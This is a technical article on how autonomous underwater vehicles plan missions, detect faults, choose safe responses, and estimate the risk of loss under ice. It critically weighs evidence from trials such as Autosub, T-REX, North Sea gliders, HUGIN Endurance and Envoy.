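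During the four-hour sediment survey, T-REX generated 188 commands that an operator would otherwise have had to write in advance. It took no samples outside the target features on either survey. This means it had no false alarms, but it doesn't measure how much of each feature the vehicle missed, and no scripted vehicle ran alongside for comparison. Planning used less than 1% of a slow processor's time on average, so computing power was not an obstacle.

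A goal-based planner typically fails because its model is wrong or incomplete. It may also produce a valid plan from false information, such as a wrong position estimate. Writing the model is difficult too. *Towards deliberative control in marine robotics* (Rajan, Py and Barreiro, 2013) reported that T-REX was in regular use at the institute. According to Thierauf, T-REX is no longer maintained because its specialised modelling language kept it from spreading beyond a small group of operators.

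DINOS-R, Thierauf's replacement for Sentry's script, uses the common programming language Python instead. It had its first deep-sea test in March 2025. The team gave it the goal of surveying a zone and ending at the surface, and the software put the descent, calibration, survey and ascent in the right order. It also computed survey lines that covered the zone, but for safety the team replaced them with lines from an earlier dive. Half an hour before the survey was due to end, the operators used sound to send a new goal of being ready for recovery. The software planned the steps for the ascent, and the vehicle surfaced normally.

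The dive showed that the planner could order the steps and accept a new goal under water. It did not test whether the vehicle would change its own plan because of something it discovered. The rewritten software also had some coordinate errors, which Thierauf attributes to the implementation rather than the design.

According to *Persistence, Reach & Payload Delivery*, a promotional article in Ocean News, software from the American naval supplier Metron has spent over 1,000 hours in the water on missions with little or no communication, and has replanned without human intervention. The article doesn't describe what the software replanned or how often it chose well. A demonstration planned for March 2027 is meant to cover 1,400 nautical miles (2,600 km) autonomously at depths of more than 200 m.

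### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

A planner that expects each action to have one result will choose badly when currents are hard to predict. The standard way to include uncertainty is a Markov decision process, which has four main parts:

- **States** are the situations the vehicle can be in, such as a position and a time.
- **Actions** are its choices in each state.
- **Outcome probabilities** T(s, a, s′) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.
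- **Costs** C(s, a, s′) measure what each step uses up, such as time or energy.

The planner looks for the action with the lowest expected total cost, counting everything that may follow. The lowest expected cost from state s is:

V(s) = minₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · [ C(s, a, s′) + V(s′) ]

Suppose a direct route takes 10 hours, but there is a 30% chance of a strong current that would make it take 20. Its expected time is 13 hours, so a sheltered route that always takes 12 hours is better on average, even though the direct route is faster 70% of the time. If the operators instead define the goal as meeting a ship within 11 hours, the direct route is better because it is the only one that can arrive in time.

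This method also assumes that the vehicle's state is known. Under water, the vehicle usually has only an estimate, so the planner has to work with a probability for each possible position. That makes the calculation much larger, because the planner must also consider how each action would change those probabilities.

### Gliders in the North Sea

The glider study by Darvariu and colleagues avoids most of this difficulty by treating each surfacing as a state. At the surface, a satellite fix gives the glider's position. The planner then chooses a direction for the next dive, which lasts three or four hours, to minimize total dive time.

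The planner tests its options in a simulator that adds random errors to forecasts of the currents and to the glider's motion. It builds a tree of possible dives and surfacing points, and searches the branches that look promising more heavily. It runs eight of these searches in parallel, each with 5,000 or 10,000 trials, and chooses the most common answer. The planner runs on a server ashore while the glider floats at the surface.

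Three gliders tested the system in 2025, one in the northern North Sea and two beside a floating wind farm off Scotland. Each went back and forth between two points. The team compared the planner with the usual method, in which the glider heads straight for its goal on every dive. The table gives the averages per crossing.

| Glider | Straight to goal, hours | Planner, hours | Straight to goal, km | Planner, km |
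|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern North Sea | 23.1 | 22.7 | 22.6 | 20.5 |
| North of the wind farm | 40.4 | 28.9 | 49.1 | 38.4 |
| South of the wind farm | 21.4 | 26.8 | 29.3 | 33.0 |

The planner did better with two gliders and worse with the third. Only the reduction in distance in the northern North Sea was statistically significant (p = 0.041). The reported reduction was 9.55%, although the study's averages imply 9.1%. With six comparisons in the table, one result at that level could easily be due to chance.

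The large differences near the wind farm are hard to interpret. In the northern North Sea, the two methods alternated after every round trip. At the wind farm, the gliders used only the straight method for weeks, then only the planner for about two weeks or more, before the methods began to alternate. Changes in weather and tides could therefore account for much of the gap in either direction. In 46% of crossings there, the system also relied on dead reckoning to count the goal as reached while the glider was still under water.

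In simulation, the planner shortened every type of crossing, by up to 9.88% in time and 16.51% in distance. But the simulated currents were close to the forecasts, and every instruction reached the glider. At sea, gliders surfaced an average of 1.1 to 1.6 km from the simulator's central prediction, after dives of 3 to 6 km.

In earlier trials, only about 89% of instructions got through, so each set included extra waypoints to last the glider about a day. A missed message disrupts a planned route more than a straight one, because a glider that steered to one side to allow for a current may turn back towards an old waypoint. The team also drew a safety zone around each wind-farm route to keep the gliders away from turbines and ships. The northern glider surfaced outside its zone 27 times, about a fifth of its surfacings. When this happened, the system overrode the planner and sent the glider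 towards the middle of the zone.

The trials are good evidence that software can replace routine piloting for months. They are weaker evidence that the planner does better than a simple rule, and they don't test planning on a vehicle that stays submerged. Such a vehicle would have to run the search on its own computer, with an old forecast and an uncertain starting position.

### Speed, energy and dropped tasks

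The 30-day mission described earlier poses a planning problem that a vehicle could solve with very little computing: how fast to travel against a current, and what to give up if energy runs short. Let h be the fixed electrical load, kv³ the propulsion power at speed v through the water, and c the speed of a head-on current. The vehicle advances over the seabed at v − c, so the energy it needs per metre is:

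E = (h + kv³) / (v − c)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best speed:

2kv³ − 3kcv² = h

With no fixed load (h = 0), this simplifies to v = 1.5c. At that speed, the vehicle moves forward at only half the current's speed. With a fixed load, the best speed is higher.

Take h = 40 W and k = 44 W·s³/m³, which give a best speed in still water of 0.77 m/s, the average speed for the mission. The vehicle then uses 21.7 watt-hours per km. Against a current of 0.35 m/s, the choices are:

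| Speed through the water | Speed over the seabed | Energy per km |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 m/s | 0.42 m/s | 39.7 Wh |
| 0.90 m/s | 0.55 m/s | 36.4 Wh |
| 0.99 m/s (best) | 0.64 m/s | 35.9 Wh |
| 1.12 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 36.7 Wh |

Speeding up from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s uses 8% less energy here, so slowing down to save energy would be a mistake. A vehicle that could reach 1.12 m/s would stay on schedule using only 2% more energy than the minimum.

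Now suppose the vehicle may use 50 kWh, not counting an emergency reserve, and can't exceed 0.90 m/s. In still water the whole mission would take 43 kWh. But the current opposes it for all 700 km of the outward trip, which uses 25.5 kWh instead of 15.2 and leaves 24.5 kWh. The survey needs 13 kWh in still water. Whether the vehicle can finish it depends on the current during the return trip:

- If the current keeps its direction and helps the vehicle home, the return takes 10.1 kWh. The vehicle can complete all 600 km of survey lines.
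- If the current dies away, the return takes 15.2 kWh. The vehicle has enough energy for about 430 km of lines and should drop the other 170 km.
- If the current reverses and opposes the vehicle again, the return takes 25.5 kWh. The vehicle is already short of energy and should turn back without surveying anything.

As a general rule, the vehicle should start a task only if its remaining energy covers the task, the trip home from where the task ends, and the reserve. The estimate for the trip home should allow for worse currents than the average forecast, since running out of energy is usually worse than leaving a survey incomplete. People choose the size of both this allowance and the reserve. If a broken unit suddenly increases the electrical load, the same calculation applies with the higher load.

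The vehicle also has to choose which tasks to drop. A simple approach is to drop those with the least value per kilowatt-hour, after allowing for how each omission changes the route. In a survey, the value of a line depends on how well measurements from neighbouring lines predict what the vehicle would measure there. Jakkala, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use such predictions in *Informative Path Planning with Guaranteed Estimation Uncertainty* to find a near-shortest route that keeps the calculated uncertainty at every point below a set limit. The route can skip places that are easy to predict.

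A measurement at one place reduces the uncertainty at another by an amount that depends on the correlation ρ between them. If the prior variance is the same at both places and the measurement is perfect, the variance at the other place falls to 1 − ρ² times its prior value, so halving the standard deviation takes a correlation of at least 0.87. Field tests of the method used a surface vehicle and an underwater vehicle to map water depth. The method's guarantee applies only to the statistical model. The calculated uncertainty depends on where the vehicle measures, regardless of what it finds, so the vehicle could still miss an unexpected wreck on a line it skips.

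### Whether to surface

A satellite fix or a new message is useful only if it could change what the vehicle does next. A position error of a few kilometres may not matter during a long transit over open, deep water, but it could ruin a survey that is about to start.

The time lost by surfacing also depends on whether the vehicle is in transit or surveying. At the Autosub's descent rate of 0.2 m/s, going up from 1,000 m and back down takes 2.8 hours. During a transit, the delay is only about 6 minutes plus the time afloat, because the vehicle keeps moving forward at about 0.74 m/s while it climbs and dives. During a survey, the vehicle could have covered roughly 7.5 km of survey lines in the time the trip takes. In both cases, the trip uses about 0.17 kWh at the power assumed above, a small part of the energy budget.

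A position fix taken at the surface also loses accuracy as the vehicle descends. If the seabed is out of sonar range and the vehicle can't measure the current, a current of 0.1 m/s would carry it 500 m from its estimated position during the descent. Surfacing would therefore improve the estimate only a little for a well-calibrated vehicle that is 0.9 km off, but a lot for one that is 3.9 km off because of a worse speed log.

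The remaining cost is the risk of collision, detection or capture. A simple rule is to surface if:

(p₀ − p₁) · V > C + q · L

Here p₀ is the chance that the survey fails without a fix and p₁ the chance that it fails with one. V is the value of the survey, C the time and energy that surfacing uses, q the chance of being hit or discovered at the surface, and L the resulting loss. Suppose L is 20 times V, and C is small enough to leave out. If a fix would cut the chance of failure from 50% to 5%, surfacing is worthwhile as long as q is below 2.25%. If a fix would cut that chance only from 8% to 5%, q has to be below 0.15%.

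The vehicle can estimate p₀ from its calculated position uncertainty, if that figure is realistic. It has little basis for estimating q, since a distant radar or a ship with its engine off may give no warning. L is even harder to estimate on a covert mission, because discovery could have political consequences that no onboard sensor can measure. People would have to supply q and L or replace the calculation with a fixed rule.

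The decision to surface should also account for the chance of receiving new orders. If there is a 10% chance that people have changed the orders and an 89% chance that the transfer works, surfacing will change the plan about 9% of the time. That may justify a few minutes on the surface in empty water, but not a trip through a shipping lane.

Many vehicles surface on a timer. MOOS-IvP has a behaviour that brings the vehicle up at set intervals, waits for an event such as a satellite fix, and then restarts the timer. Surfacing times are easy to predict, which helps recovery crews, but the timer does not adjust for how uncertain the position is or who might be nearby.

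### Handling objects on the seabed

DARPA's Angler programme aimed to develop an underwater robot that could find and physically handle human-made objects on the deep seabed without satellite navigation or human help. This is a harder problem than choosing a route. A gripper has to be within centimetres of its target, while a survey can tolerate a position error of many metres. The robot would need to find the object with sonar or cameras and then position itself relative to it, rather than rely on its estimated latitude and longitude.

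Planning is also harder because a failed attempt can change the scene. A clumsy grip might move the object, break it or stir up enough mud to block the cameras' view, and the next step of the plan would no longer apply. DARPA's description of Angler sets out goals, not sea trial results, so it is not evidence that a vehicle has done this work unaided in the deep ocean.

### Language models as mission planners

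None of the planners in the sea trials above used a large language model. T-REX and DINOS-R use explicit rules about each action's requirements and effects, and the North Sea system searches through simulated dives. OceanChat, a 2023 research system, does use one, but its tests took place in a simulator. The language model turns an instruction in ordinary words into a goal, and conventional planners then work out the tasks and the route. These tests are evidence that a language model can help people specify a mission, but they don't show that it can manage one at sea.

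Running a model on board would take energy as well. A computer that drew 50 W continuously would use 36 kWh in 30 days, over a third of what the Autosub can carry. The vehicle could save most of that by switching the computer on only when it needed a new plan.

A mistaken plan could do much more harm. Thierauf's team has begun adding formal rules to DINOS-R, such as never entering a given zone or always finishing with a minimum battery charge, and is testing software that checks plans against them. The same checks could reject a language model's dangerous plan before the vehicle acted on it, but only if the rules covered the danger.

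## Detecting faults and choosing a safe response

Even a plan that obeys every rule can fail because of a fault, such as a rope jamming the propeller. Brito and Griffiths report in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (2009) that Autosub3, a fast survey vehicle from the National Oceanography Centre, developed a fault about every 5.4 hours on its early missions. Many of these faults were minor, such as a position fix that took over an hour to arrive. Others would have stranded the vehicle if no ship had been nearby.

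To handle a fault, a vehicle out of contact has to notice an abnormal reading, find the cause, judge what it can still do, and respond. A mistake at any step can lose the vehicle over a small fault or end a mission needlessly.

### Faults over a 30-day mission

Suppose faults serious enough to end a mission occur at a constant rate λ. The chance of getting through a short time Δt without one is 1 − λΔt. Multiplying these chances over the whole mission gives the reliability formula:

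R(t) = e^(−λt)

With one mission-ending fault per 1,000 hours, λ is 0.001 per hour. A 30-day mission lasts 720 hours, so the vehicle's chance of finishing, R, is e^(−0.72), or about 49%. To finish 95% of the time, it could have only one such fault per 14,000 hours, which is more than a year and a half of continuous running.

At Autosub3's fault rate, a vehicle would have about 133 faults of all kinds in a 720-hour mission. For it to finish even 49% of such missions, no more than one in 185 faults could end the mission. Halving that share would raise the completion rate to 70%, as would halving the number of faults. Autosub3's fault rate is probably too pessimistic for a mature vehicle, since most of its early campaigns aimed to expose weaknesses.

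The constant rate is also a simplification, because bad connectors tend to fail early, while wear and marine growth take time. After the Autosub Long Range's five-week voyage, Phillips and colleagues found small marine animals growing on the propeller hub and on the levers that move the rudder and stern planes. The growth had no measurable effect on drag, but it would have had more time to build up on a longer voyage.

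### Noticing an abnormal reading

The simplest detector is a fixed threshold, which raises an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit. Tightening the limit catches more faults but causes more false alarms. Many systems therefore raise the alarm only after a reading has stayed beyond the limit for some time. If each reading from a healthy sensor has an independent 5% chance of crossing the limit, the chance that five in a row will cross it is one in 3.2 million.

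That calculation assumes the errors are independent, but at sea they often aren't. The Autosub Long Range surfaces if its sonar readings show the seabed too close for more than ten seconds. At the edge of the continental shelf, false readings lasted longer than that and repeatedly forced it to surface. Phillips and colleagues think plankton or other particles probably caused them, since the trial coincided with the spring bloom.

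A model-based detector compares each measurement with a prediction. The difference is called the residual:

r = measured value − predicted value

The vehicle in the planning example needs about 20 W of propulsion power at 0.77 m/s and 32 W at its top speed. If weed on the propeller raises the power at 0.77 m/s to 26 W, a fixed alarm at 40 W stays silent, but the residual is 6 W. A method called CUSUM adds up residuals to pick out small, lasting changes:

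Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + rₖ − d)

Here d is an allowance for ordinary error. Random errors mostly cancel out, but if d is 2 W, a steady 6 W residual adds 4 W to the total at each reading, so an alarm set at 40 W goes off after ten readings.

Residuals indicate faults reliably only if the model is accurate. An unexpected current, for example, can make a healthy glider look faulty. *General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets* (2023) addresses this problem using the glider's speed, heading and track. The method was tested on data from four real deployments, but it is meant to warn human pilots, who can check for a current themselves.

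Some faults leave no residual. After the failed compass calibration described earlier, the Autosub was off course for about two days. The steering and the position estimate relied on the same wrong heading, so the track would have looked correct on board, and only a satellite fix revealed the error.

A learned detector trains on data from healthy operation and flags whatever looks different, so it needs no hand-written model. *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes* (2026) combines the two approaches to diagnose faults in thrusters, which are exposed to wear, corrosion, marine growth and debris. It fits a model to a moving window of recent measurements and adds a Gaussian process, a statistical method that learns from data and estimates how uncertain its predictions are.

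Tests on aerial drones show that a high detection rate can bring many false alarms. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) compares four detectors of slight propeller damage. One is a statistical test of whether a model of a healthy drone or a damaged one fits the data better. Two are autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce healthy data and reproduce other data poorly. The table gives each detector's false-alarm rate when it is set to catch 80%, 90% or 95% of the damage.

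| Detector | Catching 80% | Catching 90% | Catching 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | 20.4% | 46.0% | 69.4% |
| Autoencoder | 41.9% | 75.2% | 91.2% |
| CUSUM | 55.1% | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Autoencoder for sequences | 71.3% | 85.5% | 94.4% |

The study also reports that the statistical test caught 81% of the slightest damage with a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is hard to reconcile with the table unless the two results come from different splits of the data. On a second drone with chipped, bent or cut propellers, all four detectors did well and the ordinary autoencoder did slightly better than the others, so the ranking depends on the fault.

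The study describes a 20.4% false-alarm rate as acceptable where missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm. That may be true if a technician can inspect the propeller. A submerged vehicle that ran the fault check once an hour would get about 147 false alarms in 30 days, so it couldn't surface or turn back each time.

### Finding the cause

Different faults change different readings. A rope around the propeller raises motor power and lowers speed through the water. A head-on current leaves both normal but lowers speed over the seabed. A Doppler velocity log (DVL) that reads too low produces the same pattern as the current, so the vehicle may not be able to tell them apart until it gets a position fix.

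The faulty part may also be a sensor rather than the machinery it measures. Furlong and Brito (2009), in *Reliability Case Notes No. 4*, traced an aborted Autosub6000 mission to the failure of the sensor that reports the angle of the vehicle's stern planes. They concluded that a similar failure under ice would cause the loss of Autosub3, which used the same actuator.

People also struggle with diagnosis. *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007) lists Autosub3's faults mission by mission. On one mission, a network failure sent the vehicle to the surface, and tests traced the general problem to badly crimped connectors only much later. On another, the operators had put a couple of waypoints in the wrong place, and they stopped a healthy vehicle because they thought it was missing its waypoints.

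Software can learn to diagnose faults from human corrections. In *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (2025), researchers pushed or held back a remotely operated vehicle while a program tried to identify what was wrong. When thruster disturbances were new to the program, it mostly described symptoms and averaged 2.6 on a scale where 5 means naming the correct cause. After a person corrected it, it averaged 4.6 on similar disturbances. Each average covers only five trials. A UUV out of contact can't receive corrections during its mission, so it would have to learn from them before departure.

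### Judging what the vehicle can still do

The cause matters less than whether the vehicle can still steer, hold its depth and navigate. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) gives a simple measure for one fault, a weight that slides forward inside the hull and pushes the nose down:

χ = Δx / Δx_knee(U)

Here Δx is how far the vehicle's centre of gravity has moved, and Δx_knee(U) is the largest shift that the elevators (the fins that control pitch) can counteract at speed U. The vehicle can continue if χ is below 1, but should abort if χ is above 1, because the elevators then reach their limit and the vehicle sinks below its intended depth.

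In the simulator, the largest manageable shift is 40 mm at 1.45 m/s but only 24 mm at 1.13 m/s, because the force on a fin grows roughly with the square of speed. A 30 mm shift is manageable at the higher speed (χ = 0.75) but not at the lower one (χ = 1.25), so slowing down would make the vehicle lose control, even though it looks like a cautious response. The fault is also harder to spot during a dive, because the nose is supposed to point down.

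The platform uses such cases to test whether a language model makes the right choice. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one on a vehicle in a lake. The vehicle had a faulty lower rudder, and the software detected that the vehicle was not following its route properly. The language model widened the turns from a radius of 4 m to 12 m and cut the speed from 2 knots to 1. Before the vehicle acted, a conventional program checked the new route against the area's boundary, the speed limits and the tightest turn possible with a faulty rudder. The route passed the first time, and the vehicle completed its mission.

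A run with a healthy rudder produced no false alarms, but one run is weak evidence of the rate over a month. The lake trial doesn't test Chen and colleagues' claim that the method can handle unforeseen faults without fixed rules, because the designers had clearly foreseen rudder faults. Their software has an on–off indicator for rudder health as well as the turning limit. Chen's team tested strong cross-currents and DVL faults only in simulation.

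### The possible responses

| Response | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use a backup | A spare sensor or actuator still works | Both may share the fault, such as a bad power supply |
| Continue with less | The vehicle can still steer and navigate well enough | A second fault may leave no way home |
| Turn back | The vehicle can reach a safe recovery point | The return takes energy and working navigation |
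| Surface under power | The water above is clear | Ice, ships or capture |
| Drop ballast | Propulsion or power has failed | The vehicle floats up wherever it is and can't dive again |
| Settle on the seabed | The hull can withstand the depth and someone can find it | Deep water crushes the hull, or a trawl catches it |
| Scuttle (sink it deliberately) | Capture would be worse than loss | The owner loses the vehicle, its data and evidence of the cause |

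The last three are hard or impossible to reverse without outside help, so it usually makes sense to try the others first. Delay is also risky, because a leak or a failing battery can remove options within minutes. Phillips and colleagues describe how the Autosub's operators deal with this by choosing beforehand whether the vehicle should surface, stop or abort for each type of abnormality. The vehicle needs a separate rule for a missed message when nothing is broken.

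The emergency equipment can also fail. Before one Autosub3 mission, the crew couldn't load the abort weight because its holder had bent. According to Griffiths and Trembanis, the weight might have dropped out during the mission if nobody had noticed the bend.

A vehicle with several dead thrusters may still be able to surface under power. *Cross-platform Learning-based Fault Tolerant Surfacing Controller for Underwater Robots* (2025) simulates failures of up to seven of a vehicle's eight thrusters, always leaving one vertical thruster working. It also disables up to three of the four rudders on a torpedo-shaped vehicle. A surfacing controller is useful only where the vehicle can surface safely.

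### When surfacing loses the vehicle

In open water, a vehicle that surfaces can report its position, and a ship can collect it. Griffiths and Trembanis show how much the risk from a fault depends on location, using one that occurred in the North Sea in 1999. Seven hours after launch, a software bug made Autosub1 circle endlessly at its working depth. The crew found it easily by listening for its acoustic beacon. An expert judged that the same fault would have a 0.1% chance of causing a loss in open water, 0.3% near the coast, 10% under sea ice and 70% under an ice shelf.

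An ice shelf is the floating edge of an ice sheet, typically 180 m thick at its seaward end. A vehicle that drops its ballast there rises until it rests against the underside of the ice, where neither satellites nor ships can reach it. Drilling down to it is sometimes possible, but this is very expensive and requires knowing its position accurately. Thinner sea ice can break antennas, block satellite fixes and muffle the acoustic beacon, according to *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss*.

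A vehicle that surfaces in a shipping lane risks collision, and if it can't dive again, it stays in the lane until it drifts out or someone collects it. Near an adversary, whoever first reaches a disabled vehicle on the surface can in practice keep it.

A better response under ice is often to keep going. In 2009, Autosub3's collision avoidance failed 55 km inside the cavity under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica, and the vehicle hit the ice. It ended the mission early and navigated back to the meeting point in open water with a damaged nose.

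Operators could therefore program a vehicle to keep its ballast and head for open water whenever there is ice overhead. To apply that rule, the vehicle must detect whether it is under ice. A wrong position estimate could make it drop its ballast too early or keep it after the ice has ended, although an upward-looking sonar would provide a check. The rule does not help if the propulsion has failed.

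### Autosub2 under the Fimbul Ice Shelf

Autosub2 became trapped under the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica on 16 February 2005, during its second mission there. It was beneath 250 m of ice, about 15 km from the shelf's seaward edge. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*, the vehicle's beacon gave the team its exact location, but they had no way to recover it.

The cause of the loss can only be inferred, because nobody could examine the vehicle. The board of inquiry attributed it to a technical failure on board, and judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). According to Autosub3's fault log, that vehicle goes to the surface when a mission is aborted. If Autosub2 worked the same way, there is about an even chance that a response meant to save the vehicle pinned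 it under the ice.

The board also estimated where the fault originated: 52% for manufacture and assembly, 25% for maintenance, 14% for design, 7% for operations and 1% for external factors. These percentages are the agreed opinion of a group of experts, not measured frequencies, and Griffiths and Trembanis warn that reaching agreement this way is prone to groupthink. The board's criticism of management depends less on such estimates. The board found sound engineering practice but no formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk.

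### Ran under the Dotson Ice Shelf

In 2022, Ran, a vehicle owned by the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, travelled more than 1,000 km back and forth under the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica over 27 days (University of Gothenburg, *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*). The project leader, Anna Wåhlin, said that experience from over 40 missions below ice had given the team confidence (National Oceanography Centre, 2024).

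In January 2024, on the last planned dive of a new expedition, Ran did not appear at its programmed meeting point. The icebreaker Araon broke off its journey home, and the crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but found nothing, according to *Underwater droid AUV Ran has gone missing under an Antarctic glacier* (2024).

Accounts differ on when and where Ran disappeared. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration (ITGC) says it disappeared on the first weekend of February, but this can't be right, because the university had already announced the disappearance on 31 January in *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024). "Doomsday Glacier" is the Thwaites Glacier, where Ran had made several dives that month. But Wåhlin told ITGC that the last mission's target was the Dotson Ice Shelf and that Ran was "very likely" still deep beneath it.

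Even that location is inferred from the mission plan. The Autosub2 team knew where their vehicle was, which gave the inquiry some evidence. In Ran's case, the missed meeting and the failed search fit a power failure, a navigation error, a collision or an unnecessary abort equally well. The University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* announces that a large donation will pay for a new vehicle.

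### Estimating the chance of loss

After the Autosub2 inquiry, the National Oceanography Centre needed a way to decide whether to send Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier. Past losses were too few to estimate the risk from. By 2007, only two AUVs had attempted missions under an ice shelf, and both had been lost there. Autosub3 had a detailed record of faults, all of which it had survived in open water, but some of them would have been far more dangerous under ice.

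*Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) estimated risk from that record. Eight outside experts judged the probability that each of 63 faults and incidents would lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, near the coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf.

The judgements that Brito and Griffiths tabulate average out at about a 2% chance of loss in open water, 3% near the coast, 11% under sea ice and 26% under an ice shelf. The experts disagreed widely, with individual averages for the ice shelf ranging from 7% to 39%, so the researchers built separate optimistic and pessimistic models. Both the optimists and the pessimists thought a recovery line jammed around the propeller would almost certainly mean losing the vehicle under an ice shelf. The pessimists put the chance of loss there at 84% for the abort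 caused by the badly crimped connectors, which wasn't among the optimists' five worst faults.

The next step combines these judgements with the distance at which each fault appeared. An ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimate, widely used in medical research, counts each case as a death or a survival. Brito and colleagues replaced that yes-or-no result with the experts' probability:

S(r) = ∏ ( 1 − P(eᵢ) / nᵢ ), over all faults with rᵢ ≤ r

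S(r) is the chance of surviving to distance r. P(eᵢ) is the judged chance that fault i causes a loss, rᵢ is the distance at which the fault appeared, and nᵢ is the number of records that extend at least that far. For example, if there are ten records and a fault at 5 km has an 80% chance of causing a loss, survival drops to 1 − 0.8/10, or 92%. If nine records continue to 20 km, where a fault has a 30% chance of causing a loss, survival drops to 0.92 × (1 − 0.3/9), or about 89%.

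In the optimistic model for an ice shelf, the chance of survival fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 km and by only 2 more in the next 70 km. This suggested that running the vehicle for 30 km in open water under supervision would be an inexpensive way for the crew to catch many of the early faults before it goes under the ice.

The centre's director set an acceptable risk for each of four possible sets of missions, from 10% for the smallest to 23% for the largest. The first risk estimates were far higher, at 26 to 56% for the smallest set and 64 to 96% for the largest. The team redesigned a faulty actuator, removed its mission's faults from the data and added 28 to 48 km of supervised travel. With these changes, the estimates met the limits, but the calculation also assumed that Autosub3 would complete ten short missions without a fault, which it had not yet done.

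When the vehicle hit the ice in 2009, three of the centre's own experts judged that the incident had had a 58% chance of causing a loss. The team added this to the model and fitted a smooth Weibull curve:

S(x) = exp( −(x / 3,055)^0.5716 )

Here x is the distance in kilometres. An exponent below 1 means the risk per kilometre falls as the mission continues, whereas in the constant-rate formula it stays the same. Brito and Griffiths put the risk at about 5% for each of two further missions, with 100 km under the ice and 48 km of supervised travel. The curve gives that figure only if the 48 km are part of the 100. If all 100 km come after the supervised stretch, the risk is about 8% per mission, or 15% for both, compared with 9% in their assessment.

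The director approved both missions, and Autosub3 returned safely. It covered 510 km under the ice over the whole campaign. This outcome is reassuring about the vehicle, but it is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because a vehicle with a 15% risk of loss would also usually return.

*A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* extends the method to different kinds of sea ice and support ships, without a new panel of experts for each case. One fault it considers occurred in the Amundsen Sea, under complete ice cover mostly about 2 m thick. The upper end of the estimated chance of loss for that fault rose from 3–10% to 20–30%, partly because the ship could barely move through such ice to reach a stranded vehicle.

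None of these estimates extends to a 30-day mission. Autosub3 had a range of 400 km. If the Weibull curve held for 2,000 km, a vehicle would have a 46% chance of surviving that distance under an ice shelf. But that figure depends on the risk per kilometre continuing to fall, and no vehicle in the data had been at sea long enough for wear and marine growth to make the risk rise again.

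## What trials show and how much they can prove

Several newer vehicles have travelled much further than Autosub3's 400 km range, at least one of them entirely under water. These voyages are the best public evidence that a long mission without contact is feasible. But most accounts come from the vehicles' builders, who seldom say how much help the vehicles had.

### The longest public voyages

Envoy, built by the Canadian company Cellula Robotics, stayed submerged for 385 hours (16 days) on power from a hydrogen fuel cell. It covered 2,023 km at an average speed of 1.46 m/s, according to Marine Technology News' *Cellula Robotic Envoy AUV Surpasses 2,000km Submerged on Hydrogen Fuel Cell*. It made more than 4,000 turns and other manoeuvres, about one every 500 m, which took more energy than a straight run would have. Marine Technology News' *Cellula Robotics, DRDC Collaboration on Long-Endurance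 AUV Development* (2026) reports that the vehicle belongs to Canada's defence research agency. Neither account gives the location, the navigation aids or the final position error. Neither rules out that operators followed Envoy and sent it orders by sound while it was submerged.

HUGIN Endurance, an 8-ton Norwegian vehicle, has the best-documented claim to have worked alone. Kongsberg Discovery's *Smashing AUV records, HUGIN Endurance completes a multi-week fully autonomous mission*, published in September 2024, describes a voyage of 1,200 nautical miles (2,220 km) at depths of 50 to 3,400 m. The vehicle received its last position update 10 hours into the dive, from a transponder placed beforehand, and then had no human interaction or outside help with navigation. It travelled in straight legs of up to 300 nautical miles and surveyed about 120 km² of seabed in less than 48 hours.

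Kongsberg Discovery puts the position error on return at about 0.02% of the distance travelled, or roughly 440 m. That is a fifth of the 0.1% used as an ambitious target in the dead-reckoning example. An unmeasured current of 0.1 m/s would have added 440 m of error in an hour and a quarter, so the vehicle was probably measuring its speed over the seabed nearly all the way. But the company doesn't give the route, and on a round trip the vehicle could have been much further off course midway.

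The public record of Dive-XL, an extra-large vehicle from the American company Anduril, is less clear. In December 2024, Breaking Defense's *Anduril self-funds robot submarine testing to court US customers* reported that Dive-XL had spent 100 hours under way off California. Anduril planned to follow this with a fully submerged voyage of more than 1,000 nautical miles (1,850 km), expected in the first half of 2025 according to Mobility Engineering's *Autonomous Undersea Vehicle Completes 100-Hour Demonstration*.

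In March 2026, the US Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit selected Anduril for the Combat Autonomous Maritime Platform project (CAMP), which aims to get extra-large vehicles into service quickly. In a press release reproduced in Naval News' *DIU and U.S. Navy select Anduril for XL-AUV program*, Anduril claims the longest demonstration of any extra-large vehicle to date, but gives no distance, duration or date. This could be the 1,000-mile voyage or the 100-hour one, which Mobility Engineering had already described as the longest for a vehicle of this class.

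RINA's *The extra-large AUV* gives Dive-XL a "maximum demonstrated range" of 2,000 nautical miles, but it describes only the 100-hour voyage. Covering 2,000 nautical miles in that time would require an average speed of 20 knots, over five times the average for Anduril's fleet. Fletcher (2026), in *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel*, gives a similar figure for the vehicle's capability, citing Anduril's product page. The "demonstrated" range may therefore be a design figure.

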